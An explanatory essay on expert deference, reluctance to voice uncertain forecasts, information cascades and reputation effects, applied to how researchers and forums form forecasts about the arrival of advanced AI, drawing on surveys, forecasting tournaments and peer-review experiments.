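# Expert deference and the social barriers to stating forecasts about advanced AI

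## What do deference and fear of public error mean in a new field?

Expert deference is the habit of adopting another person's judgement because of who they are, without assessing their reasons. Everybody defers on most subjects, usually to their benefit. A patient, for example, has little alternative to taking a cardiologist's word. Deference is harder to justify in a young field, because few people have had the chance to prove themselves right. It tends to go with a second habit, which is keeping uncertain views to oneself for fear of being wrong in public. Both habits matter for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since governments and companies have to plan for it years ahead without knowing who forecasts it well. Most research on these habits comes from other fields, and there is less direct evidence about AI researchers.

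### Deferring and staying silent

Suppose a forecaster has spent some months studying whether AI systems will be able to do any remote office job by the end of 2029, and she puts the chance at 20%. At a workshop, a famous colleague calls the idea absurd, and the chair asks whether anyone disagrees.

She may reason that he has built more of these systems than she has and probably sees something she has missed, so that her estimate drops to 10%. That is deference. Or her estimate may stay at 20% while she says nothing, because she does not want people to remember her for it if nothing happens. That is fear of public error. The room hears the same thing in both cases, namely his forecast and no other. An anonymous ballot would bring out the difference: the silent forecaster would write 20% on it and the deferring one 10%. (People can also do both at once, and probably often do.)

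Her original 20% is her independent impression, which is what she would believe from assessing the arguments herself, before adjusting for what others think. It can include arguments she got from other people. If the colleague had explained that electricity supply cannot grow fast enough, and she had found this convincing, her independent impression would have changed without any deference. Her all-things-considered view is what she believes after also weighing other people's opinions. If "absurd" means 1% and she gives his number the same weight as her own, that view is 10.5%; if she gives his number a quarter of the total weight, it is about 15%. The vocabulary goes back to blog comments from 2008, according to the entry *independent impression* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence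 all things considered".

Her fear has some basis. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that things she calls 20% likely happen about one time in five. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, she will look wrong on four out of five of those forecasts, and each time the colleague will look right. But a single non-event is hardly a reason to trust him more. If she said 20% and he said 1%, a non-event favours his forecast by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, while the event itself would favour hers by 20 to 1. Ten unrelated questions of this kind, all ending in non-events, would favour him by roughly 8 to 1, which is a fair reason to start trusting him more. She knows that few audiences do this arithmetic.

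### What people are forecasting

Her question at least had a date and a fairly clear target. Much of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and definitions of it vary enough to change the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists about eight. One requires systems that can perform most economically valuable work. Another requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, on which the model GPT-5 scored 57%, and a third requires systems that automate nearly all AI research. Forecasters also differ over which event they are dating. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since the computer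 scientist is predicting when a capability will exist in a laboratory and the economist is predicting when it will spread through the economy.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and is best given as probabilities over dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ so much. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those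 who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

Those answers are three years old, and expectations have changed since. By early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2033, though for a target that is easier to hit than most definitions of AGI. The effect of wording on the answers is a more lasting lesson than the dates. A colleague who calls "AGI by 2029" absurd may be rejecting a claim the forecaster never made, and neither of them will find out if the forecaster keeps quiet.

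### When expert judgement deserves weight

How far she should move towards him depends on whether his confidence is a sign of accuracy. The standard account of when it is comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement and Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition works, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had long practice in that environment, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

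Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, even though at first they cannot say how. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, in Kahneman and Klein's view, because their environment offers almost no valid cues. Uncertainty alone does not rule out skill, since good poker players learn to recognise a favourable bet even though the game involves a lot of chance.

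Forecasts of advanced AI only partly meet the condition of regularity. The computing power used for training has grown along fairly steady trends. Sarma and colleagues rate those trends as a robust signal but specific dates for AGI as a weak one, because computing power is necessary for new abilities but does not guarantee them. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that follows from enough work and money, and people can predict its timing fairly well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote, and they asked how anyone would predict the date of a proof. They argue that if building AGI also requires insight, timelines should have much wider margins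 of error.

The position is worse on feedback. No AGI forecast has yet been conclusively proved right or wrong, so nobody can have learned from the result. Nearer milestones give some feedback. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. By the same arithmetic as before, a solution by that date would favour the first group over the second by 2.7 to 1, and the lack of one would favour the second group by 3.7 to 1. Either result would be useful, but it would teach forecasters much less than a nurse learns in a month.

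Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his hunches come true. AI forecasts have a milder form of this problem, because an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may help make it come true.

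In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Performance depended largely on the nature of the task. The table applies his ten task properties to forecasts of advanced AI, relying mainly on Sarma and colleagues for the facts.

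| Experts tend to do well when | Forecasts of advanced AI |
|---|---|
| the object of judgement stays the same | No: four companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025 |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Partly: chips are things, but investors and regulators also set the pace |
| they agree on what they are looking at | No: several definitions of AGI compete |
| the problem is fairly predictable | Partly: computing trends are, the resulting abilities less so |
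| people expect some errors | Yes, in principle |
| the task repeats | No: AGI arrives once, if it arrives |
| feedback is available | Not for AGI; some for nearer milestones |
| objective analysis is possible | Partly: models exist, but estimates of key inputs differ by orders of magnitude |
| the problem breaks into parts | Yes, for forecasters who take the trouble |
| decision aids are common | No: there are few models, with little independent checking |

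Armstrong and colleagues count tolerance of error as the only unambiguous advantage that AI timelines have on this list. The advantage seems fragile because it depends on the audience, and it disappears where colleagues treat a missed 20% forecast as a blunder.

None of this shows that AI researchers forecast no better than anyone else. Armstrong and colleagues reported that expert and non-expert predictions looked alike, and Sarma and colleagues repeat the finding. But Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, had shown a decade earlier that it rests on a mistake (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The analysis seems to have used a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions as if it recorded whether they were experts, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the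 correction. The claim was still circulating in 2026, which is a small example of deference to a published result.

### Building AI and forecasting it

The famous colleague has real expertise. People who train AI models repeatedly learn within days or weeks whether a change has helped, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein require for expertise. But they learn very little from that work about whether a forecast for 2029 is sound. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. For example, a financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to see where the expertise ends.

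Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and say the respondents may also lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, lack expertise in AI research. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

The forecaster has good reason to listen when her colleague explains what current systems cannot do, but much less reason to adopt his 1%. She should give little weight to how forcefully he said "absurd". According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well a person's information fits together, which is little evidence of its quality. To avoid being swayed by a famous name, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining the same prediction coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber,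 and seeing whether it becomes more or less believable.

### Why a new field makes both habits worse

In an established field, reputation can rest on observed performance. Researchers who study firefighters mostly identify the experts by asking their colleagues, which works because the colleagues have seen the results of their work. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by superior and reproducible performance. Forecasters of AGI have no such performance to show yet, so their peers have to judge them by technical achievements, seniority or a striking prediction that came true. Relying on one correct prediction is risky because it takes more predictions to distinguish skill from luck. Sarma and colleagues add that the field may be "pre-paradigmatic", historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose members do not yet share standards for what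 counts as evidence. Newcomers who cannot tell which arguments are good will be tempted to judge them by who is making them.

The same conditions encourage silence. Our forecaster may wait years before anyone can say whether 20% was reasonable, while the embarrassment of contradicting a famous person is immediate. Scientific norms also encourage caution. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, some eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. His argument was speculative, but that did not make it wrong. Cotra largely defends the conservative rules of science because she expects that looser rules would help the case for vaccine bans more than the case for sensible AI policy. But she worries that science may not keep pace with AI. A trial in early 2025 found that AI tools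 slightly slowed experienced programmers. When the researchers tried to study the tools of late 2025, the trial design no longer worked because participants were so unwilling to risk having to work without AI.

Silence then encourages more silence. Suppose ten other people at the workshop also give about 20%, but none of them speaks. Each sees nobody object and concludes that the rest agree with the famous colleague. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the concept about a century ago, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). EBSCO's *Pluralistic ignorance* uses the everyday example of a student who does not ask a question because nobody else looks confused.

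*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries, found that people underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that Americans underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half. Both studies concern the general public and a much older debate, so they show that such misperceptions can be large, but not whether AI researchers have them.

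A poll of the workshop could correct the error, though how people learn the result may matter. If the organiser sends it to each person privately, everyone knows that 20% is a common view, but nobody knows whether the others have read the message. If she reads it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A person who then says "20%" need not fear being seen as a lone eccentric. Even so, the effect may be small. In the 11-country study, telling people the true level of agreement changed little. It slightly raised their willingness to voice a pro-climate opinion, but the estimate for that was compatible with no effect.

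### What silence costs

Other people cannot check a forecast that stays private. If the event happens in 2029, the forecaster may remember having given it a 20% chance, but she has no public record to help others decide whom to listen to next time. The shortage of track records that led people to defer therefore continues.

An unstated forecast also can't be combined with others. If eleven people silently hold forecasts of 20% and a twelfth says 1%, the average of all twelve is about 18%, but the group hears only the 1%. The distortion can also run the other way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, suspected that people who thought AI was imminent had been more likely to publish predictions than people who thought it was distant. If so, the public record leaned towards early dates.

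Finally, people cannot act on a forecast they have not heard. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for events they consider unlikely when the consequences would be grave enough. A ministry has reason to write a contingency plan if it hears a probability of 18%, but may reasonably spend its time on something else if it hears 1%.

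## When does following experts help a group's forecasts, and when does it spread errors?

The forecaster at the workshop who puts the chance at 20% still has to decide how much to defer to a famous colleague who puts it at 1%. Philosophers have a strong case that people in her position should revise their estimates more than most of them do. But that case concerns what one person should believe. If everyone in a group follows the advice, the group's forecast can be worse than if everyone ignores it. Much depends on whether people form their own estimates before they defer, and on how much of the total weight goes to one person.

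### The case for deferring

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) argues that someone who disagrees with a peer should think herself no more likely to be right than the peer is. By a peer, he means someone she would have expected, before looking at the question, to be right in half of their disagreements. In his example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. If the first friend could trust her own eyes a little more and be, say, 70% sure that she is right, then after a long series of races she could credit herself with being right in about 70% of their disagreements. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without ever having seen an official result, which Elga finds absurd. The same reasoning applies when the two are not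 peers. If she would have expected the other person to be right in 80% of their disagreements, she should now give him an 80% chance of being right in this one.

On this view, if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, a person's own careful assessment counts for only a hundredth of the total. Elga accepts this and points out that anyone would give up their answer to an arithmetic problem if 99 people equally good at arithmetic agreed on a different one.

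He makes an exception for answers that seem crazy. When two friends divide a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust her own sum, because she would have said in advance that if her friend's answer seemed insane to her, the friend had probably made a mistake. The famous colleague may think he is in the same position when he calls the forecaster's view absurd. But if she finds his 1% just as absurd, the strength of their reactions doesn't show who is right unless one of them has a record of being right in such disagreements.

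Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by a more statistical route. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally competent and has heard all his reasons, thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only these two numbers should say 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, the outsider would make smaller errors than someone who always leaned towards Adam or always towards Beatrice. Adam knows more than the outsider, but Lewis argues that his 80% already reflects this extra information, so he would count it twice if he leaned towards his own view. If individual errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When the other person knows far more, their view should get more than equal weight, just as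 someone with a sundial who can see an atomic clock should go by the clock.

Lewis argues that the mavericks who turned out to be wrong are more numerous and less memorable than those who turned out to be right. This is his answer to the usual objection, which names a maverick whom the experts ridiculed and who was later proved right. Even people with a reputation for good contrarian bets are, in his experience, "right more often than chance, but not right more often than not", though he bases this on his impression of people he has watched and has no data. When such a person attacks a consensus, others should become less sure of it but not switch sides. Lewis has more trouble with the objection that modesty refutes itself, since only a minority of philosophers who work on disagreement accept a view like his. He exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant.

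In practice, the harder problem is knowing whom to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether vastly more powerful explosives are on the way. Most explosives specialists would have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, this person would have to recognize that the question is really about physics, which is already part of the experts' work. Someone asking about AGI similarly has to choose among machine-learning researchers, economists and professional forecasters.

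Elga's argument has a similar limit. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about all these related questions, she never counted Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view does not require her to change her mind. Disputes about AI look rather like this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions clustered. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that operators could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Each camp could also point to gaps in the other's knowledge. About 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very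 different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the proportions are rough.

On Elga's account, members of one camp need not give much weight to the other camp's conclusions, though he insists that they should still listen to its arguments. They will therefore defer mainly to people who already agree with them, who are the least likely to have evidence they lack.

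### Why someone still has to supply evidence

If everyone only deferred, there would soon be no opinions worth deferring to. Lewis accepts this too, saying that modesty could be "parasitic on a community level". List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, show how this problem can arise among people who all want to be right.

The argument starts from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that the members judge independently. A majority of 11 such people will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A member who understands this, and who wants to be right or to protect a reputation for being right, should find out what the majority thinks and say the same. Her own accuracy improves, but her vote no longer adds any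 evidence. Anyone who mistakes it for an independent judgement will count 61 independent votes out of 101 for one side, when there are really 60 out of 100. One free-rider does little harm, but the other 100 members have the same reason to copy the majority.

The order in which people speak and revise makes a large difference. If all 101 people first state what they privately think and only then revise, they will end up unanimous and the group will be as accurate as before. The group loses only the size of the original majority, which would have shown how strong the evidence was. If they speak in turn and revise as they go, the later speakers may never reveal what they privately thought.

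The same problem arises when people share probabilities. Suppose Beatrice's own estimate is 40%, and she moves to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, whose own estimate is also 40%, then consults them both. The three independent impressions average 53%, but the numbers Charlie has (80%, 60% and 40%) average 60%, because Adam's opinion reached him both directly and through Beatrice. Lewis therefore thinks the independent impression is usually the more helpful number to publish, and the all-things-considered view is mostly for private use.

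To estimate how much deference is too much, one commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess the weight of a cow one after another. Each announces a mixture of a fresh observation and the average of the guesses so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Individuals still gained from deferring, up to the point where the running average made up about 78% of their guess, though that figure depends on the commenter's assumptions. If everyone defers to that degree, the first of 100 speakers accounts for about 39% of the final average. If everyone gives the running average half the weight, the first speaker still accounts for about 11%, compared with an equal share of 1%.

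### How accurate have the experts been?

All this matters less if the experts are very accurate. The best-known evidence that they often are not is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the 1980s onwards, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. As a group, they did little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who forecast within their own speciality did no better than experts from other fields, though both easily beat undergraduates. Those whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident. Kahneman and Klein would not expect skill to develop in long-range political forecasting, so these results are weak evidence of how well, for example, engineers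 can forecast next year's chips.

A closer test for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

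| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are better treated as little more than one question, which would favour the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would require the questions to be independent. The results are a reason to listen to specialists on AI progress, but not to ignore everyone else.

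Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so both kinds of expertise helped. Still, the individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. They also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

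The best support for Lewis in these results is that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But pooling forecasts cancels only errors that differ from person to person. On AI, both groups erred in the same direction, and no weighted average of 9.7% and 24.6% can exceed 24.6%.

Short-range accuracy was also almost no help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100.

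### How cascades start

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to copy those before her, whatever her own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses this idea to explain why large numbers of people settle on the same behaviour and sometimes abandon it suddenly, even when none of them is foolish or timid.

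Suppose several researchers must say in turn whether a new training method will work. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. When the evidence for yes and no is equal, a researcher goes with her own evidence.

The first researcher says what her evidence suggests. The second also says what his evidence suggests, because if it conflicts with hers, the two pieces cancel and he goes with his own. The first two answers therefore reveal what both people know. If both say yes and the third researcher has evidence for no, she is outnumbered two to one, so she says yes too. The fourth knows she would have said yes whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her answer, and he and everyone after him face the same two-to-one majority. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel and the third relies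 on her own evidence, as the first did.

The first two people are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and the process begins again. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. After ten people have spoken, the chance that a cascade has started is above 98%.

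A researcher who joins a cascade is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if she relies on her own evidence. But the group's accuracy never rises above 80%, even if a thousand people join. A majority vote among five researchers who had not heard one another's views would be right almost as often (79%), and a vote among 101 such researchers would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that a small amount of new public information can overturn a cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. In the example, one published test result pointing to no would be enough to make the next doubter say what she thinks, even if the result is no more reliable than a single researcher's evidence. This assumes that people know how little evidence the agreement rests on. An audience that only counts opinions will see a thousand experts on one side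 and one test on the other, and a mistaken consensus could last much longer than the model implies.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt created almost exactly this situation for *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. Students did not know which urn was in use. Each drew a ball privately, then guessed the urn aloud, and correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in more than 70% of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some of them were wrong. So people do behave this way when they know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is, but nobody knows that about AI forecasts.

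The students also had only two possible answers, and a full cascade needs answers coarse enough to hide differences in private evidence. A forecaster who would have said 35% on her own evidence, but says 25% after hearing several others say 20%, still reveals that her evidence pointed higher. If people at a workshop give numbers, they will reveal some of their private evidence even if everyone defers, but they may not if they say only "soon" or "absurd".

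### When one voice counts for half

Opinions about AI timelines mostly spread more slowly than this, as people read one another and adjust over months. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model of this process in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own and other people's. As long as the weights link everyone, directly or through others, and each person keeps some weight on her own view, the group settles on a single number. That number is a weighted average of the initial estimates, and a person's influence is the weight on her initial estimate.

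Suppose that 100 forecasters independently estimate the year in which AGI will arrive, and that their errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and no shared bias. The standard deviation of the group's error is then

10 years × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀²),

where the *w*s are the forecasters' influences, which add up to 1. If all have equal influence, the squares add up to 0.01 and the group's error is 1 year. If one prominent figure has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest, the squares add up to slightly over 0.25 and the error is about 5 years. Asking only four people, and weighting them equally, would have done as well.

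More followers would not help, because the prominent figure's error contributes 5 years however many other people there are. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved more generally, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), that as a group of this kind grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

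Ordinary politeness can give a prominent figure half the influence over a group's forecast. Suppose that in each round of discussion the 99 other members move a tenth of the way towards his estimate, and he moves a tenth of the way towards their average. Nobody looks especially deferential, yet the group will settle exactly halfway between his original estimate and the average of the others' original estimates. If he moves only a twentieth of the way each time, his influence rises to two-thirds, and if he never moves, they all end up at his number.

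One expert might deserve half the weight in a group's forecast. If errors are independent, that weight is ideal when the expert's typical error is about 1 year and everyone else's is 10. It still beats equal weights as long as the expert's error is below about 1.7 years. So the group would need reason to think the expert roughly six times as accurate as its other members, and no one has a record of forecasting AGI that could show this.

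A group can lose just as much accuracy without a leader if its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because everyone has read the same few reports, an equally weighted average of their forecasts will also have an error of about 5 years.

### Does talking to each other make groups less accurate?

Experiments on this question seem at first to disagree. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw no other answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. The students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not reliably improve. Their closer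 agreement was therefore not a sign of greater accuracy.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola studied 1,360 people who answered estimation questions online. The average estimate became more accurate after people saw their contacts' answers, provided everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group's average moved towards that person's estimate, and whether this made it more accurate depended on whether that estimate was in the direction of the truth.

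In DeGroot's model with equal influence, the average would not have changed. The average improved because people whose first estimates were good revised them less, so they gained influence without being appointed as experts. Lorenz and colleagues mainly measured how far opinions converged, which can happen whether the average gets better or worse. Together, the two studies suggest that social influence helps when people follow those who know more, and does harm when they follow those who are merely visible.

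Both experiments used questions with known answers, and Becker and colleagues' result depends on knowledgeable people revising their estimates less than others do. That is plausible when the question is how many sweets are in a jar. On AGI, a person may also resist revising her forecast because she has defended a date in public for years, and we can't infer from either study which reason is more common among AI forecasters.

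### Whom forum users followed in 2022

There is one small piece of direct evidence on whom people follow about AI timelines. In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where AI risk is a frequent subject, to name the three people they deferred to most, in order. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the results.

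The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Cotra then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had written a long report estimating when the computing power needed for transformative AI would become affordable. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

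Three of the five most popular people in the survey were also, to some extent, a single source. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views relied on similar assumptions and arguments. Lewis had complained in 2017 that the same communities talked about thinking for oneself but practised something close to "fawning obeisance" towards a few thought leaders. The survey only partly supports his complaint. A handful of names did dominate, but many respondents named themselves, and one commenter was surprised by how varied the rest of the list was.

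It is hard to say how many of those who named themselves had really worked out their own view. Respondents decided for themselves how much checking turns a borrowed opinion into an independent one. Having a view of one's own is also flattering in these communities, and commenters pointed out that people might be tempted to claim one even anonymously, since they may not like to admit the truth to themselves. One commenter suggested reading the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?" Some of the less popular names on the list probably deferred to the popular ones, which would make deference more concentrated than the tally suggests. The survey did not measure how much weight people gave to each name, so it can't be used to calculate how many independent forecasters the group was equivalent to.

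The respondents were also self-selected, and Clarke and McCaffary doubt that the sample represents even the users of the two sites, let alone AI researchers. The answers date from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both the forecasts and the prominent forecasters have changed since. Field's more recent survey covered what AI experts believed and which concepts they knew, but not whom they followed.

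The same names appear in the 2022 tournament, which ended in the month of the survey. Cotra had recently moved her 50% date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, one team cites that change as an argument for earlier dates. The team also points to the forecasts of Cotra, Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, and reasons that without strong arguments to the contrary "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who have studied the question at length. That was sensible, and the team was open about it, as Clarke has urged people who report timelines to be. But anyone who heard Cotra's date from forum users and then looked to the tournament for a second opinion would have got one based partly on Cotra's views.

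## How does a scientist's standing affect who is heard?

People can defer only to forecasters they have heard of, and in science, reputation has a large effect on who gets heard. At the workshop, the famous colleague's 1% estimate would probably have reached more people than the forecaster's 20% estimate, even if she had spoken up. Three studies have measured this kind of advantage in settings where a scientist's standing can be separated from the quality of the work. None concerns AI forecasts, for which the evidence is a handful of well-known episodes.

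### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) describes the advantage that famous scientists have in getting credit. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more and those who have little lose even that. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery independently, the famous one gets too much of the credit. One physicist had seen a famous man get the credit for something he had also worked out early in his career, and he now suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found such testimony persuasive because the laureates were admitting to an advantage they had themselves.

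Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but might be useful to science. A typical chemist at the time read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers needed a way to choose, and an author's record was a reasonable guide. The harm comes when editors and referees judge a paper by its author. Merton's example was a manuscript by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh, from which his name had somehow been left off. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton admitted that the evidence on how often this happened was mostly anecdote and gossip.

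Eminent scientists may get more attention because their work is better, so more anecdotes would do little to show whether standing itself affects who is heard. Testing that requires presenting the same work under different authors' names.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's prominence affects researchers' willingness to review a real finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. Both also helped run the study. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted if the invitation named Smith, 28.5% if it named Inoua and 30.7% if it named nobody.

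The cleanest comparison is among reviewers whose invitation didn't name an author. They agreed to review the paper before they could know who wrote it, and then each received the same paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
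| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers can reasonably expect a laureate's paper to be good, especially where parts of it are hard to check. But the name also affected how they judged the reasoning in front of them. About 20% agreed that the data supported the conclusions when the paper carried Inoua's name, and about 60% when it carried Smith's. This suggests that people can't reliably set a name aside while they assess an argument, which makes it harder to separate an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. A forecaster may sincerely report her own assessment of a colleague's reasons and still have rated them more highly because they were his.

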